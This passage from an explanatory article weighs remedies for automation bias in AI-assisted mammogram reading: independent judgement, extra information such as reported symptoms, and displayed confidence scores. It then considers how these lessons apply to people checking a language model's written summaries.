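A person who has information the machine lacks may catch an error the machine can't detect. A second, less correlated sample gives the same advantage in Fleming and Daw's model of confidence. In the Swedish trial, the AI analysed only images, but radiologists could also recall women who had reported symptoms, such as a lump. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls (26%) among examinations with scores of 1 to 9, compared with 11 of 416 (3%) among those with a score of 10.

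Symptoms therefore often led radiologists to recall women whom the machine had rated as lower risk. This is what an independent source of information should do, but Lång and colleagues don't say how many of those 114 women had cancer, so the benefit is unproven. The drawbacks include the work of collecting the information and examining women who turn out to be healthy.

### Showing uncertainty

Software can easily show the machine's confidence. Dratsch suggested this as a safeguard in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but the experiment didn't test it. It can work only if the machine tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and earlier sections showed that it often isn't.

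The AI in Taib's experiment showed a suspicion score next to each mark, which may have helped readers dismiss false alarms. But readers get no score for a cancer the AI doesn't mark. A score for the whole examination avoids this problem, but it can also mislead them. DOTmed quotes Gommers on an eye-tracking experiment in which low scores seemed to reassure readers and high scores led them to look more closely, so a low score on a mammogram with cancer could make a miss more likely. Median reading time in Taib's experiment also rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

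Of the three remedies, having the person judge separately has the best evidence, and giving them different information, where it is available, has the best rationale. Showing uncertainty is the easiest but has the weakest support.

### Checking written answers

Evidence from mammograms may not apply to people who check a language model's writing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, separates perceptual tasks, such as finding a lesion in an image, from open-ended reasoning about a diagnosis and treatment. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both perceptual tasks.

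Separate judgement also takes longer for written work. A radiologist can examine a mammogram in under a minute, but a lawyer who wants to judge a contract before seeing the model's summary has to read the whole contract, so the summary saves little time. If the lawyer reads the summary first, it may influence which clauses seem important, and a penalty clause missing from the summary is as easy to overlook as an unmarked cancer. A faster compromise is to read a random sample of contracts before opening their summaries. This would not catch omissions in the other summaries, but it would show how often the model leaves out something important.
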